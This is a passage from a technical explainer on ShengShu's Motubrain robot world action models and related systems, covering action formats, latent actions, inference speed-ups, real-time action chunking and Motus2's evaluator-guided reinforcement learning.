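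Freezing the video stream protects what it has learned from internet video. The action stream starts with random weights and makes large errors at first, which might damage that knowledge if they could change the video stream too. The disadvantage is that the video stream can't adapt to help the action stream, for example by representing the exact position of a fingertip more clearly. In Motus, the Tsinghua group instead trained the two streams together at this point. Neither group has published a direct comparison of the two approaches.

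The team freezes the video stream in the second stage but keeps the video loss, because it can still train the action stream. Through the shared attention in the middle layers, video tokens draw on action tokens, so the action stream affects the predicted video. If the recorded action opens the gripper, training can reduce the video error by adjusting the action stream until it passes this information on in a form the video stream can use, and the predicted video shows the flower falling. The frozen video stream thereby becomes part of a world model that responds to planned movements.

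The two kinds of data also get different amounts of noise in training. The team uses a "timeshift" of 6 for video and 1 for actions. In the form common among video generators, a shift of $k$ turns a noise level $\tau$ into

$$\tau' = \frac{k\,\tau}{1 + (k-1)\,\tau}.$$

A shift of 1 changes nothing, while a shift of 6 raises the median noise level of the training videos from 0.5 to about 0.86. As a result, the action stream is often trained to predict exact movements while the future video is barely recognisable. According to the team, this makes the predicted actions more robust and speeds up training.

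### One format for the movements of every robot

Many robots record their movements as joint angles. For the same grasp, an arm with six joints and an arm with seven produce lists of different lengths, and even two arms with the same number of joints need different angles if one has a longer forearm. Motubrain's actions describe the hand instead of the joints, using ten numbers for one arm and twenty for two. Each set of ten contains three numbers for the position $p$, six for the rotation $R$ and one for the gripper $g$.

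The team measures each action from the hand's pose at the moment of the conditioning image. With $(p_s, R_s, g_s)$ for that starting pose and $(p_i, R_i, g_i)$ for the pose at step $i$, the action is

$$e_i = \left(p_i - p_s,\; R_s^{-1} R_i,\; g_i\right).$$

The formula subtracts the starting position, expresses the rotation relative to the starting rotation and leaves the gripper value as it is.

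In this example, two robots are each about to carry a branch to a vase. Robot A is a tall humanoid, and robot B is a pair of short arms on a bench. Positions are in metres from each robot's base, in the order forwards, left and up.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | (0.40, 0.20, 0.95) | (0.25, 0.10, 0.15) |
| Target position | (0.45, 0.10, 1.05) | (0.30, 0.00, 0.25) |
| Starting turn about the vertical | 30° | −10° |
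| Target turn about the vertical | 50° | 10° |
| Gripper | Closed | Closed |

The absolute numbers have little in common. After subtraction, both hands move 5 centimetres forwards, 10 to the right and 10 up, and both turn by 20 degrees. If −1 stands for a closed gripper, both robots have the same action:

$$(0.05,\,-0.10,\,0.10,\;\; 0.94,\,0.34,\,0,\,-0.34,\,0.94,\,0,\;\; -1).$$

The six numbers in the middle are the first two columns of the matrix for a 20-degree turn, from which software can calculate the third. The robots' raw data describe rotations with quaternions, which need only four numbers, but the six-number version avoids an ambiguity. Every rotation has two quaternions with opposite signs, so identical hand poses can have opposite labels. A network that learns averages would be pulled towards a value between the two labels, which would not describe the pose.

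The team rescales only the gripper value, to a range from −1 to 1, and leaves the other numbers in physical units, so a five-centimetre movement is 0.05 for every robot. Rescaling each robot's data to a standard range would have given the same movement different values on robots with different reach.

Plain subtraction gives the change in position in the coordinates of the robot's base, so the numbers depend on which way the base faces. If robot B's base faced a quarter turn to the left, the same movement through the room would become (−0.10, −0.05, 0.10). The rotation doesn't depend on the base's direction, but it changes if an engineer mounts the gripper at a different angle. The recordings therefore need common conventions for base direction and gripper angle, and the technical report doesn't specify any. The format describes where the hand should go but doesn't guarantee that the arm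 can get there. The robot's own software still has to find suitable joint angles.

### Post-training for one robot

Post-training starts from the weights of the second stage and uses the top of the pyramid, typically 50 to 100 recordings from the target robot. In simulation, pretraining on other robots raised the success rate of the best version of Motubrain by between four and five percentage points.

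The team trains two versions at this point. The simpler one, which is non-autoregressive, takes the current image and the instruction and generates one block of video and actions. It has no information about earlier events except what the current image shows. In the flower task, a vase can look almost the same before and after the robot has sprayed it, so a single image may not show whether the job is done.

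The autoregressive version also receives earlier images. For training, the team cuts each recording into consecutive chunks. The network processes all the chunks of a recording at once, but an attention mask lets the tokens for each chunk use only clean video from earlier chunks and nothing from later ones. When the robot is working, newly recorded camera images replace the clean video. Because this history is real footage, errors in the predicted video don't accumulate from chunk to chunk. The team doesn't add noise to the conditioning image in this version.

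The team never gives the network its earlier actions as input, because they would break the common format. Movements in each chunk are measured from the robot's pose at the start of that chunk, so "10 centimetres to the right" is measured from a different starting point in each chunk.

### How Motus learned movements from unlabelled video

The largest difference between how Motubrain and Motus are trained is that Motus's action stream learned directly from video of people, while Motubrain's does not. The Tsinghua group, which publishes its code as thu-ml, wanted its action stream to benefit from large-scale pretraining as the video and language models do. Most video has no record of actions, so the group extracted a substitute from the images and called it a latent action.

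The starting point is *optical flow*, which assigns each pixel an arrow showing where it moves from one frame to the next. If a hand carries a branch to the left, the arrows on the hand and branch point left, and the wall behind them has none. A human hand and a metal gripper produce similar arrows, and the colour of the branch makes no difference.

A program called DPFlow calculates the arrows, and the group turns them into a colour image. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, reduces this image to four tokens of 512 numbers each. A small network then reduces those 2,048 numbers to 14, about as many as a two-armed robot needs for a real action.

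Nothing in this procedure guarantees that the 14 numbers have anything to do with motor commands. The group therefore added a second objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \lambda_a \left\| a_{\text{real}} - a_{\text{pred}} \right\|^2 + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed flow. For examples with known robot actions, the second pulls the code towards those actions. The third, with a weight of one millionth, keeps the codes from spreading out too far. The training data was 90 per cent unlabelled examples and 10 per cent labelled ones. Some of the labelled examples came from a robot that moved its arms at random to cover the range of movements it could make.

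Motus has a data pyramid with six levels. The group's figures show how unequal they are:

| Level | Data | Recordings | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web data | Not listed | Behind the ready-made models from Alibaba |
| 2 | First-person human video | 230,949 | Stages 1 and 2 |
| 3 | Simulated robot tasks | 27,500 | Stages 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Random robot movements | 1,000 | Stage 2 |
| 5 | Tasks on several robots | 751,153 | Stages 1 and 2 |
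| 6 | Tasks on the target robots | 2,000 | Stage 3 |

Stage 1 trains only the video model. Stage 2 trains the whole network except Qwen3-VL to predict video and latent actions. Stage 3 replaces the latent actions with real ones from the target robot. The stages took about 8,000, 10,000 and 400 GPU hours, so stage 3 used only about 2 per cent of the computation. The fifth level is less varied than its name suggests, because 97 per cent of its recordings come from one type of robot, AgiBot's Genie-1.

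Latent actions let a model learn about movement from far more material, but optical flow is an imperfect measure of hand movement. When a person wearing a camera turns their head, the whole image shifts, even if their hands are still. A hand moving straight towards the camera produces weaker flow than one moving sideways at the same speed.

The second stage raised Motus's success rate in randomised simulation from 81.9 to 87.0 per cent. Latent actions may explain only part of this gain, because the second stage also trained the model further on 27,500 recordings from RoboTwin, as many as the benchmark's own training set contains.

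### Why the press release doesn't fit the technical report

ShengShu's April press release describes Motubrain's training in terms that fit Motus better. The differences are easiest to see side by side:

| | Press release on Motubrain | Technical report on Motubrain | Motus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of data | Six | Four | Six |
| Training stages | Three | Two of pretraining, then post-training | Three |
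| Latent actions | Yes | None described | Yes |
| Training signal for the action stream | Motion from unlabelled video | Recorded hand movements | Latent actions, then recorded actions |

The stage counts are consistent, since two stages of pretraining and one of post-training make three. The pyramids are harder to reconcile, because Motubrain's has only four of Motus's six levels, without the simulated tasks and the random movements. ShengShu might have used such data without reporting it. The technical report does mention that a model of this kind could learn from recordings without a task, but the description of the actual training doesn't include them.

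The two accounts are incompatible on latent actions. In Motubrain's first training stage, the action stream doesn't change while the network learns from unlabelled video. In the second stage, the action stream learns from measured hand poses.

The simplest explanation is still that the press release reused a passage from material on Motus. ShengShu could instead have left a latent action system out of the technical report as a trade secret, or the press release could describe another internal version of the model, but nothing published so far supports either idea.

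Under the published method, ordinary films of people improve only Motubrain's video predictions, and any benefit for the robot's movements is indirect. A robotics company might conclude from the press release that the model can learn new hand movements from such films. The experiments on latent actions all concern Motus.

### Motubrain 2.0 brings human movements back

ShengShu published much more about its training data with Motubrain 2.0. The 20-billion-parameter model learned from about 2.5 million hours of material, according to Leiphone, whose reporter read the technical report. About 2 million hours are internet video. The other 500,000 are what the company calls embodied data: first-person recordings of people, recordings made with hand-held grippers, and recordings of remote-controlled robots.

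This is a lot by the field's standards. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a vision-language-action model, was trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories. *LingBot-VLA 2.0*, an open model from the robotics company Robbyant, was trained on 50,000 hours of robot recordings and 10,000 hours of first-person human video. The totals aren't fully comparable, however, because they include different kinds of recordings. An hour of a person cooking with a camera on their head is far cheaper to collect than an hour of a robot cooking, so Motubrain 2.0's lead in robot recordings may be much smaller than its lead in total hours.

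To combine these sources, the team developed Canonical55, a format that describes every action with 55 numbers, whether a person or a robot performed it. The April model's format uses only 20 numbers for two arms. The additional numbers presumably describe fingers and other parts that a simple gripper lacks.

The team also brought all recordings into one coordinate system and now expresses movements relative to the main camera, which deals with the weakness of the older format. If robot B's base faces a quarter turn to the left but its camera views the vase from the same direction as robot A's, a movement toward the right of the picture has the same numbers on both robots. The new format also suits human video, which has no robot base to measure from.

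Videos of people can now help train the model's actions, as they did in Motus. Motus inferred a motion code from moving pixels, while Motubrain 2.0 converts human hand movements into the same format as a robot's.

To test how much human video helps, the team added aligned human recordings while keeping the amount of data from the target robot about the same. The average success rate on four real tasks without task-specific training rose from 52.2 to 73.4 per cent, according to ITBear科技资讯's *生数科技25天直播训练，20B世界动作模型五项登顶* (2026). On one of the tasks, hanging up a pair of headphones, the rate rose from 35 to 80 per cent. This result is better evidence for the second level of the pyramid than anything in the April report, where the team never measured the effect of human video by itself.

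The conversion has to be accurate. Early in the project, about 5 per cent of the labels were wrong, which was enough to leave the model unable to tell left from right. The team later reduced the error rate to between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent.

### Twenty-five days of training in public

According to *生数科技Motubrain团队将直播Physical AI训练全流程，持续半个月* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, ShengShu began the livestream on 21 October and planned to run it for half a month. It would cover pretraining, post-training, tasks carried out by an AI agent, and experiments in which the system improves itself. Xiaomi had recently published a language model's training progress in a similar way, but developers of robot models usually show only finished demonstrations and scores.

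The pretraining broadcast ran for 25 days and covered 200,000 training steps, and viewers could follow the training curves live. The team tested 19 saved versions of the model on real robots and counted 5,624 valid trials, an average of nearly 300 per version.

Early in the broadcast, the success rate on real robots fell as training went on. The team first checked whether the model was receiving its inputs in the same form on the robot as in training, then found that one batch of recordings had the labels for open and closed grippers swapped. A robot trained on such a batch may reach the flower correctly and then open its hand when it should close it. The team corrected the labels, discarded the weights and restarted from step 0 on camera. Leiphone put the cost in the millions, without naming a currency.

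A second mistake concerned the *sampling weights*, which determine how often the training program draws examples from each source. The team switched to the full dataset but forgot to adjust these weights, and the success rate dropped from 62 to 45 per cent. Suppose the target robot accounts for 1,000 of 500,000 hours of recordings. If the program draws every hour with equal probability, only one example in 500 shows that robot. Developers therefore usually draw the scarce, relevant recordings more often than their share of the total. If they add a large new source without changing the weights, those recordings can make up too little of the training examples, even if every new recording is correct.

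The ordinary training loss barely predicted success on real robots, with a correlation of only about 0.1, according to ITBear科技资讯. A network can learn to predict reversed gripper labels as accurately as correct ones, so the loss can keep falling while the robot gets worse. The loss also measures single denoising steps at random noise levels, whereas the robot depends on the finished action. When the team generated complete actions and compared them with recorded ones, the error had a correlation of more than 0.9 with real-robot performance. Comparing versions of the model this way takes much less work than running hundreds of robot trials, but the recorded actions must have correct labels.

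ShengShu plans to release 60 of its more than 140 data-processing programs, along with 1,000 hours of robot recordings. The first batch contains 36,688 recordings from 21 different robot bodies, about 288 hours in total. The full 1,000 hours would be 0.2 per cent of the embodied data used to train Motubrain 2.0, enough for outsiders to examine the format and labels but far too little to repeat the training.

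## How the model runs fast enough to control a robot

Without optimisation, Motubrain takes 4.90 seconds to make one prediction, according to the technical report, *Motubrain*. Nearly all of this time goes into denoising, which takes 50 passes through the network at 95 milliseconds each. If one prediction covered 2.4 seconds of movement, a robot that waited for each prediction would stand still for 4.9 seconds between movements, about two-thirds of the task. By the end of each movement, it would be acting on a camera image more than seven seconds old.

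The Motubrain Team made the model predict about 54 times faster. The team also let the robot carry out one chunk of actions while the model computes the next, so the control software has to join two chunks that may not match.

### All at once or chunk by chunk

The non-autoregressive version of Motubrain predicts from the current image and the instruction alone, while the autoregressive version also receives the earlier images. Let $O_0$ be the first camera image, $O_j$ the images from chunk $j$ and $A_j$ the actions in that chunk. For chunk $k$, the autoregressive version predicts

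$$p(O_k, A_k \mid O_0, \dots, O_{k-1}, \ell).$$

All the images to the right of the bar come from the cameras.

The context contains no past actions, because Motubrain measures each action from the hand's pose at the start of its chunk. Suppose the hand moves forward 5 centimetres in each of three chunks. Its position at the end of the first chunk is +5 measured from the start of that chunk, 0 from the start of the second and −5 from the start of the third. The network trains on all the chunks of a recording at once, so both later chunks would have to use the same copy of the first chunk's actions, and its numbers would be wrong for at least one of them. Camera images don't have this problem because they aren't measured from a starting pose.

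Robbyant made a different choice for LingBot-VA 2.0, the world action model that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) presented in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*. The model's context includes past actions as well as past images. Attention takes more computation as this history grows during a task, so the developers limit the history to a fixed number of chunks.

Motubrain's autoregressive version has to do the same extra work, but the team published timings only for the non-autoregressive version. The best speed therefore comes from a different version than the headline success rates in simulation, which the autoregressive version produced.

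### From 4.90 seconds to 0.09

The team made five changes, each added to the ones before it. The last column shows how many times faster the model ran after each change than in the row above.

| Change | Denoising steps | Time per step | Time per prediction | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 95.0 ms | 4.90 s | |
| Fewer steps | 30 | 95.0 ms | 2.90 s | 1.7 |
| Compilation | 30 | 32.7 ms | 0.98 s | 3.0 |
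| FP8 arithmetic | 30 | 29.3 ms | 0.88 s | 1.1 |
| Caching | 30 | | 0.20 s | 4.4 |
| Action-only steps | 30 | | 0.09 s | 2.2 |

The team says that it could cut the number of steps from 50 to 30 because it added heavier noise to the video during training, and that the cut didn't hurt performance.

Compilation leaves the calculation essentially unchanged. Without it, a graphics processor, or GPU, runs a neural network as a long series of small operations, and loses time starting each one and moving intermediate results in and out of memory. The compiler in PyTorch, the team's software library, merges many of these operations. The team first rewrote the model to run on a single GPU so that the compiler could do this.

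FP8 is an 8-bit number format. In the variant the team chose, the values between 1 and 2 are spaced 0.125 apart. The GPU can multiply these numbers faster and has less data to move. The program converts the network's weights once, after loading them, and converts the intermediate results as it runs. Using FP8 saved only about a tenth of the time.

Caching gave the largest gain. The team took the method from DreamZero, an earlier world action model. At each denoising step $n$, the network estimates a velocity $v_n$, the direction in which to move the noisy prediction. The program compares it with the previous one:

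$$s_n = \frac{\langle v_n, v_{n-1}\rangle}{\|v_n\|\,\|v_{n-1}\|}.$$

A value of 1 means that both point in the same direction. If $s_n$ exceeds a threshold, the program reuses the latest velocity for the next few steps instead of running the network. This is reasonable because flow matching trains the network on straight paths between data and noise, along which the velocity is constant. However, the test compares only direction, so it can miss a change in speed.

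The technical report doesn't give the threshold or the number of steps the program skips at a time, but the model relies heavily on caching. At 29.3 milliseconds per pass, only six full passes fit in 0.20 seconds, so the program must skip at least 24 of the 30.

### Freezing the video while the actions improve

The last change depends on *one-way attention*, which the team added during post-training for both versions of the model. It lets action tokens attend to video and text tokens but prevents video tokens from attending to action tokens.

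For the first $N$ denoising steps, the program improves the video and the actions together. It then freezes the video as it is, passes the video and text through the network once more, and stores each layer's keys and values for them. After that, only the action tokens go through the network. Each layer compares their queries with the stored keys and adds information from the stored values to them.

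With two-way attention, the stored results would be out of date after a single step. A video token for the mouth of the vase would take in information from the action tokens, so each change in the planned movement would alter that token's keys and values in later layers. One-way attention prevents this, so the stored results stay correct as long as the video doesn't change.

The frozen video may still be very noisy. In the flower task, it might show only a blurred arm moving towards a blurred vase, and the network would work out the hand's exact path in the remaining steps. The network can use such a video because its training covered every combination of video and action noise levels. The technical report doesn't give $N$, but it describes the joint phase as short and labels the 30 steps in the final timing "action-only".

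### What 11 hertz means

The model takes 0.09 seconds to make a prediction, so it can make 11 per second, which the team reports as 11 Hz. Each prediction is a whole chunk of actions, so the robot can receive far more than 11 actions per second.

Zhang and colleagues report 225 Hz for LingBot-VA 2.0, but they get this figure by multiplying predictions per second by the 32 control steps in each chunk. One prediction takes 142 milliseconds, so the model makes about seven per second. By the same method, Motubrain would reach about 267 Hz with chunks of 24 actions. Even the times per prediction are comparable only if both models run on the same hardware.

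Motubrain runs on GPUs in the cloud, and the robot sends images and receives actions over a network. The technical report gives "end-to-end" timings but doesn't specify whether they include network time. In August 2026, Cai, Liu and Rong, three members of the Motubrain Team, published *World Action Models in Real Time*, a study of the whole control loop. They measured a median delay of 8 actions on a robot running at 10 actions per second, or 0.8 seconds to capture the image, send it, run the model and pass the commands to the robot.

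The April report says that 11 Hz exceeds typical human reaction speed. People usually take about 0.2 seconds to respond to something they see, so the claim is true only of the 0.09-second computation. A robot with the delay measured in August would take about four times as long as a person to react.

The team also calls the speed-up "essentially lossless". It reports that average success rates in simulation and on real robots changed by less than one per cent, but publishes no table of results with and without the optimisations. That precision is hard to accept for real robots, because the scored tests in the technical report had only five to ten trials per task, far too few to detect such a small difference.

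The claim is more plausible for simulation. One of two 2026 systems named *RealtimeWAM* made two other world action models, FastWAM and OpenWAM, 8.9 and 10.7 times faster without retraining them. In simulation, their success rates stayed within 0.02 and 0.53 percentage points of the originals. On five real tasks, their average success rates rose by 17.2 and 37.2 points. A simulator can wait for a slow model, but a real robot loses time and reacts to old images, so a faster model can control it better even if its predictions are slightly worse.

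### Joining a new chunk to the old one

Even a delay of 0.09 seconds would cause a short pause after every chunk if the robot waited for the next one. Motubrain therefore runs *asynchronously*, meaning the robot carries out the current chunk while the model computes the next one from the latest image.

The new chunk may not continue the old one smoothly. Suppose a kettle is between the robot's hand and the vase. The old chunk takes the hand around the left side of the kettle, while the new one, based on a slightly later image, takes it around the right. Both paths are good, but switching suddenly halfway would jerk the arm sideways.

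Motubrain adapts *real-time chunking* (RTC), a method that Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) of Physical Intelligence and the University of California, Berkeley, introduced in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*. While the model computes a new chunk of actions, the robot carries out the next few actions of the old one. RTC treats these actions as fixed and has the model fill in the rest to match, much as an image editor fills in a missing part of a photograph. The method worked with delays of more than 300 milliseconds, even when the robot had to light a match. The robot completed the same movement 20 per cent faster than when it paused between chunks.

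To find the number of fixed actions, Motubrain's control software divides the delay $\delta$ by the time between two commands, $\Delta t$, and rounds up:

$$d = \left\lceil \frac{\delta}{\Delta t} \right\rceil.$$

If the controller sends 30 commands per second, $\Delta t$ is 33.3 milliseconds. Dividing a delay of 90 milliseconds by $\Delta t$ gives 2.7, so the software fixes 3 actions.

After these actions, the software blends the two chunks. Each blended action is a weighted average,

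$$\tilde a_i = w_i\, a_i^{\text{old}} + (1-w_i)\, a_i^{\text{new}}, \qquad w_i = 1 - \frac{\rho_i\,(e^{\rho_i}-1)}{e-1},$$

where $\rho_i$ rises from 0 at the start of the blending window to 1 at its end. Halfway through, $\rho_i = 0.5$ and the old chunk's weight is 0.81. If the old chunk puts the hand 10 centimetres to the right and the new one 14, the robot moves it 10.8 centimetres. Both numbers must refer to the same starting pose, so the software has to convert the old actions first.

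The original RTC gives much less weight to the old chunk. Its formula uses the same exponential function, but the curve bends the other way:

| Position in the blending window | Weight of the old chunk in Motubrain | Weight of the old chunk in RTC (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| One quarter | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Halfway | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Three quarters | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| End | 0 | 0 |

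The Motubrain Team doesn't explain the difference, which could be deliberate or an error in the printed formula. If the software follows the formula, the robot should move more smoothly but react more slowly to new images. If the vase has moved, for example, the old plan would still outweigh the new one for the first three-quarters of the window.

RTC also uses the weights to guide denoising rather than to average the two chunks. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished chunk, compares the estimate with the old chunk and adjusts the denoising direction to reduce the difference. This requires an extra backward pass through the network. Averaging takes less computation, but it can produce a path that matches neither chunk. In the kettle example, the average of a path to the left and a path to the right goes straight into the kettle.

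The software also has to estimate how long the next prediction will take. Motubrain keeps a list of recent delays and uses the longest as its estimate. If these were 3, 3, 5 and 4 actions, the software fixes 5. According to the August study, an estimate that is too short makes the robot join the new chunk at the wrong point, so its position jumps, whereas an estimate that is too long does little harm.

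Finally, the software smooths each chunk of actions by fitting short curves through neighbouring points and adapts it to the robot's control rate. If the model produces 10 actions per second and the motors need 30 commands per second, the software fills in two intermediate positions between each pair of actions, so the hand moves at the speed the model predicted.

### Six methods on a moving conveyor belt

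Cai, Liu and Rong compared six ways of running a world action model on a two-armed robot. The model predicted chunks of 24 actions, or 2.4 seconds of movement. In the asynchronous methods, the control program requested a new chunk after four actions and allowed for a delay of eight. The robot picked up five objects from a moving conveyor belt, inserted a block into a slot, and put a bowl of food into a microwave. It tried each task five times with each method.

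*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the methods, which simulates the delay during training. The training program leaves the first $d$ actions of a recorded chunk clean and adds noise to the rest. The network learns to continue from the clean actions, and the loss counts only the actions it generates. Because the real delay varies, the program draws $d$ at random for each example. When the robot is working, the fixed actions from the old chunk take the place of the clean ones.

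This trained version of RTC needs no backward calculation while the robot is working. In Physical Intelligence's tests with the π0.6 model, the average delay was 108 milliseconds, compared with 135 for the original RTC. The two versions performed about equally well at building boxes and making espresso. In simulation, the trained version did better when the delay was two or more actions, and its lead grew with the delay.

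The August study gave points for each completed part of a task, up to 100. These are the average scores for five of the six methods:

| Method | Conveyor belt | Block into slot | Food into microwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for each prediction | 20 | 72.5 | 96 |
| Switch chunks without blending | 20 | 40 | 44 |
| Average the finished chunks | 40 | 37.5 | 80 |
| Average during denoising | 80 | 27.5 | 80 |
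| Build the delay into training | 96 | 70 | 96 |

Waiting worked well when nothing moved on its own, but it was slow. The microwave task took 85 seconds, compared with 69 with the trained method. On the conveyor belt, the objects moved on while the robot stood still. Switching without blending kept the robot moving but jerked the arm so badly that it could hardly pick anything up.

Averaging during denoising produced smooth movements and did well on the conveyor belt, but it had the lowest score in the table for inserting the block. The average of two slightly different positions can miss the slot even if both positions would have worked. The April model is likely to lose precision in the same way, because its published formula also averages the actions of the two chunks, although according to the technical report Motubrain does this before denoising.

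The original RTC, the sixth method, scored only 30 on the conveyor belt. Its extra calculation lengthened the delay, and its adjustments didn't keep the fixed part of the new chunk close enough to the old one. In a separate test on recorded data, the researchers gave the model two images taken four actions apart and compared the chunks where they overlapped. The original RTC left clear differences in the first eight actions, while the trained method and averaging during denoising brought them close to zero.

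With only five attempts per task, small differences in the scores mean little. Waiting beat the trained method by 2.5 points on the block task, but a single failed first grasp in five attempts is enough to produce that gap. The differences on the conveyor belt are too large to explain this way. The researchers also found that every method depends on matching each command to the right camera image. If the timing is wrong, no form of blending removes the jitter.

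None of the methods handles a sudden change well. If a person puts a hand in front of the vase, the new chunk should differ sharply from the old one, but blending and fixed actions both keep the two similar. The researchers call this an open problem.

### Planning from a predicted image

LingBot-VA 2.0 deals with old images differently. While the robot carries out one chunk, the model predicts what the cameras will show when the chunk ends and plans the next chunk from this predicted image. In the flower task, the model might plan how to lower a stem into the vase while the robot is still carrying it there, based on a predicted view of the stem above the opening.

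If the model kept building on its own predictions, they would gradually diverge from the real scene. Zhang and colleagues observed that a video model tends to continue a smooth imagined sequence even when real events differ from it. When the real image arrives, the program therefore puts it in the model's context in place of the predicted one, along with the actions that the robot carried out. If the stem has slipped, the next prediction starts from an image that shows the slip.

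The method requires a model that can predict how a planned movement will change the video. The developers trained LingBot-VA 2.0 specifically for this, with an additional loss. Motubrain can't make this prediction with its published control set-up, because one-way attention prevents the planned actions from influencing the video.

A wrong prediction can still spoil one chunk before the real image arrives. The developers showed LingBot-VA 2.0 picking objects from a conveyor belt and playing air hockey. They published no experiment with this part of the system switched off, so its benefit over simpler methods such as RTC is unknown.

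### Motubrain 2.0 needs only four steps

Motubrain 2.0 generates its actions in 4 denoising steps instead of 30, according to Leiphone. The team did this through *distillation*, in which a new model learns to reproduce in a few steps what an existing model does in many.

Leiphone doesn't name the method, but LingBot-VA 2.0 is one example of how distillation can work. Its developers took two neighbouring points on the original model's path from noise to a finished prediction, and trained the new model to give the same final result from both. Repeating this along the whole path taught it to jump almost directly to the end. This cut the video steps from 5 to 2, the action steps from 10 to 2, and the time per prediction from 927 to 466 milliseconds. Faster arithmetic and better memory management then cut the time to 142 milliseconds.

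The April model already used caching to skip most of its 30 passes, so cutting the steps from 30 to 4 doesn't make Motubrain 2.0 7.5 times faster. Each pass through a network with 20 billion parameters also takes a lot of computation. Leiphone reports that the new model can control real robots in real time, but doesn't give the time per prediction.

Motubrain 2.0 also changes how the model joins its chunks, using the training-based form of RTC, which had the best overall results in the August study. The network now receives the actions that the robot is already committed to and learns to continue from them. These actions belong to the same stretch of movement as the ones it must predict, so they can share a starting point and avoid the conflict that kept past actions out of the April model.

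## How later versions judge their own actions and improve

The April version of Motubrain can predict the video that should follow a planned movement, but no part of it measures whether the result is good. For example, it may correctly predict that a flower will land beside the vase, but it has no score for choosing another movement. Although it sometimes retried a failed grasp unprompted, it doesn't compare several options before it acts.

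ShengShu's next two releases, Motus2 and Motubrain 2.0, use different methods to improve their actions. The company released Motus2 on 12 September 2026, according to 钛媒体's *生数科技发布面向灵巧操作的通用世界模型Motus2*. Motus2 scores its own predictions and uses the scores both to choose movements and to learn better ones. Motubrain 2.0 came with separate software, Motubrain-Harness, which uses a language model to help plan tasks. The software changes in response to attempts on real robots.

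### Choosing how to turn a light bulb

The Chinese robotics outlet 具身研习社's *Motus2如何让世界模型形成反馈闭环* (2026) illustrates the problem with a robot screwing in a light bulb. When the bulb doesn't turn properly, the robot could keep turning, which may damage the thread; adjust its grip and apply force again, which may bring the bulb in straight; or rotate the bulb back half a turn to realign the thread. A world model can produce a video of each outcome, but the robot can make only one of these movements, so it needs a way to rank the options.

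Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Motus2*, added this ranking to the network. On the robot, it works as a loop:

1. The network generates several different action chunks from the current images and the instruction.
2. For each chunk, the network predicts the video that should follow.
3. The network scores how far each predicted result advances the task.
4. The robot carries out the chunk with the highest score, the cameras supply new images, and the loop starts again.

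One set of weights does all three kinds of prediction. Write $c$ for the context (the instruction, the recent images and the robot's current pose), $a'$ and $o'$ for the coming actions and images, and $y$ for progress on the task. The network then learns

$$p(a', o', y \mid c) = p(a' \mid c)\; p(o' \mid c, a')\; p(y \mid c, a', o').$$

The three factors are a policy, a world model and an *evaluator*. A chunk's score is the average value of $y$ under the evaluator.

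To keep this order, Bi and colleagues reversed the one-way attention rule that the April model uses for control. In Motus2, video tokens can attend to the actions, but action tokens can't attend to the future video in their own chunk. An extra score token can attend to both, and no other token can attend to it. The predicted video therefore depends on the planned movement, which the comparison requires. The rule also saves time in ordinary control, because the network can generate actions in five denoising steps without producing any video.

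Each prediction covers one chunk. In the version with touch sensing, that is 48 actions at 30 per second, or 1.6 seconds. A robot can't screw in a bulb in 1.6 seconds, so the evaluator has to detect small amounts of progress.

### How the evaluator learns what progress is

Bi and colleagues label each segment of a successful recording with the share of the remaining time that it covers:

$$r = \frac{\Delta t}{T - t},$$

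where $\Delta t$ is the length of the segment, $t$ its starting time and $T$ the length of the whole recording. In a 40-second recording, a two-second segment has a label of 0.05 at the start, 0.2 after 30 seconds and 1 at the very end. Segments from failed attempts, and from recordings that have nothing to do with the task, get the same number with a minus sign.

This lets the model use recordings that would spoil ordinary imitation learning. If a person steering the robot drops the bulb, the policy shouldn't copy the movement, but the recording still shows what happens when a hand opens too early. Only selected successful recordings train the policy, while failures train the world model and the evaluator.

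The labels are crude, since every segment of a failed attempt is labeled negative, even if the operator made no mistake until the last few seconds. The evaluator still learned to tell good stretches from bad ones within an attempt. In one failed attempt to cut reeds, the score rose to 0.27 as the robot began the cut. When the reed lifted instead of breaking, the score fell to −0.39 within two seconds. This probably works because failed and successful attempts look much alike at the start, so the network's estimate for those segments settles between the positive and negative labels.

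The score can be slow to reflect a failure. In a task where the robot had to put a phone in a box and close the lid, the score reached 0.60 once the phone was inside. Successful attempts at the four tasks shown ended only slightly higher, between 0.63 and 0.65. The score turned negative only after the robot had failed to close the lid several times. Bi and colleagues say the scores are for ranking attempts and are not probabilities of success.

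The paper also reports that the score rose from 0.34 to about 0.81 in a successful bulb attempt, but the appendix that should contain this curve shows four other tasks. All the published curves come from real recordings, but in the loop the evaluator has to score predicted video, and the paper doesn't measure how accurately it does so.

### Turning scores into training

Choosing the best of several chunks doesn't change what the network generates next time, so if chunks that turn the bulb back are rare, they will stay rare. Bi and colleagues therefore also use the scores to train the policy through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards instead of examples to copy. The training is *model-based* because the outcomes come from the network's own world model instead of a robot.

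The training program takes a situation from a recording and has the network generate eight action chunks, each with a predicted video and a score $V_i$. It turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1:

$$w_i = 0.5 + 0.5\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{V_i - \operatorname{mean}(V)}{\operatorname{std}(V)},\,-1,\,1\right).$$

The clip function limits the fraction to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose there are only three candidates for the bulb, and the evaluator gives −0.10 to continuing to turn it, 0.30 to a new grip and 0.10 to turning it back. The mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.16, so the weights are 0, 1 and 0.5.

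The update uses a method called DiffusionNFT. As in ordinary flow matching, the program adds noise to a candidate chunk and calculates the correct velocity $u^{*}$, which leads back to that chunk. A slowly changing copy of the policy estimates the velocity as $u_{\text{ref}}$, and the policy in training estimates it as $u$. The loss for one candidate is

$$w\,\big\|u_{\text{ref}} + \beta\,(u - u_{\text{ref}}) - u^{*}\big\|^2 + (1-w)\,\big\|u_{\text{ref}} - \beta\,(u - u_{\text{ref}}) - u^{*}\big\|^2,$$

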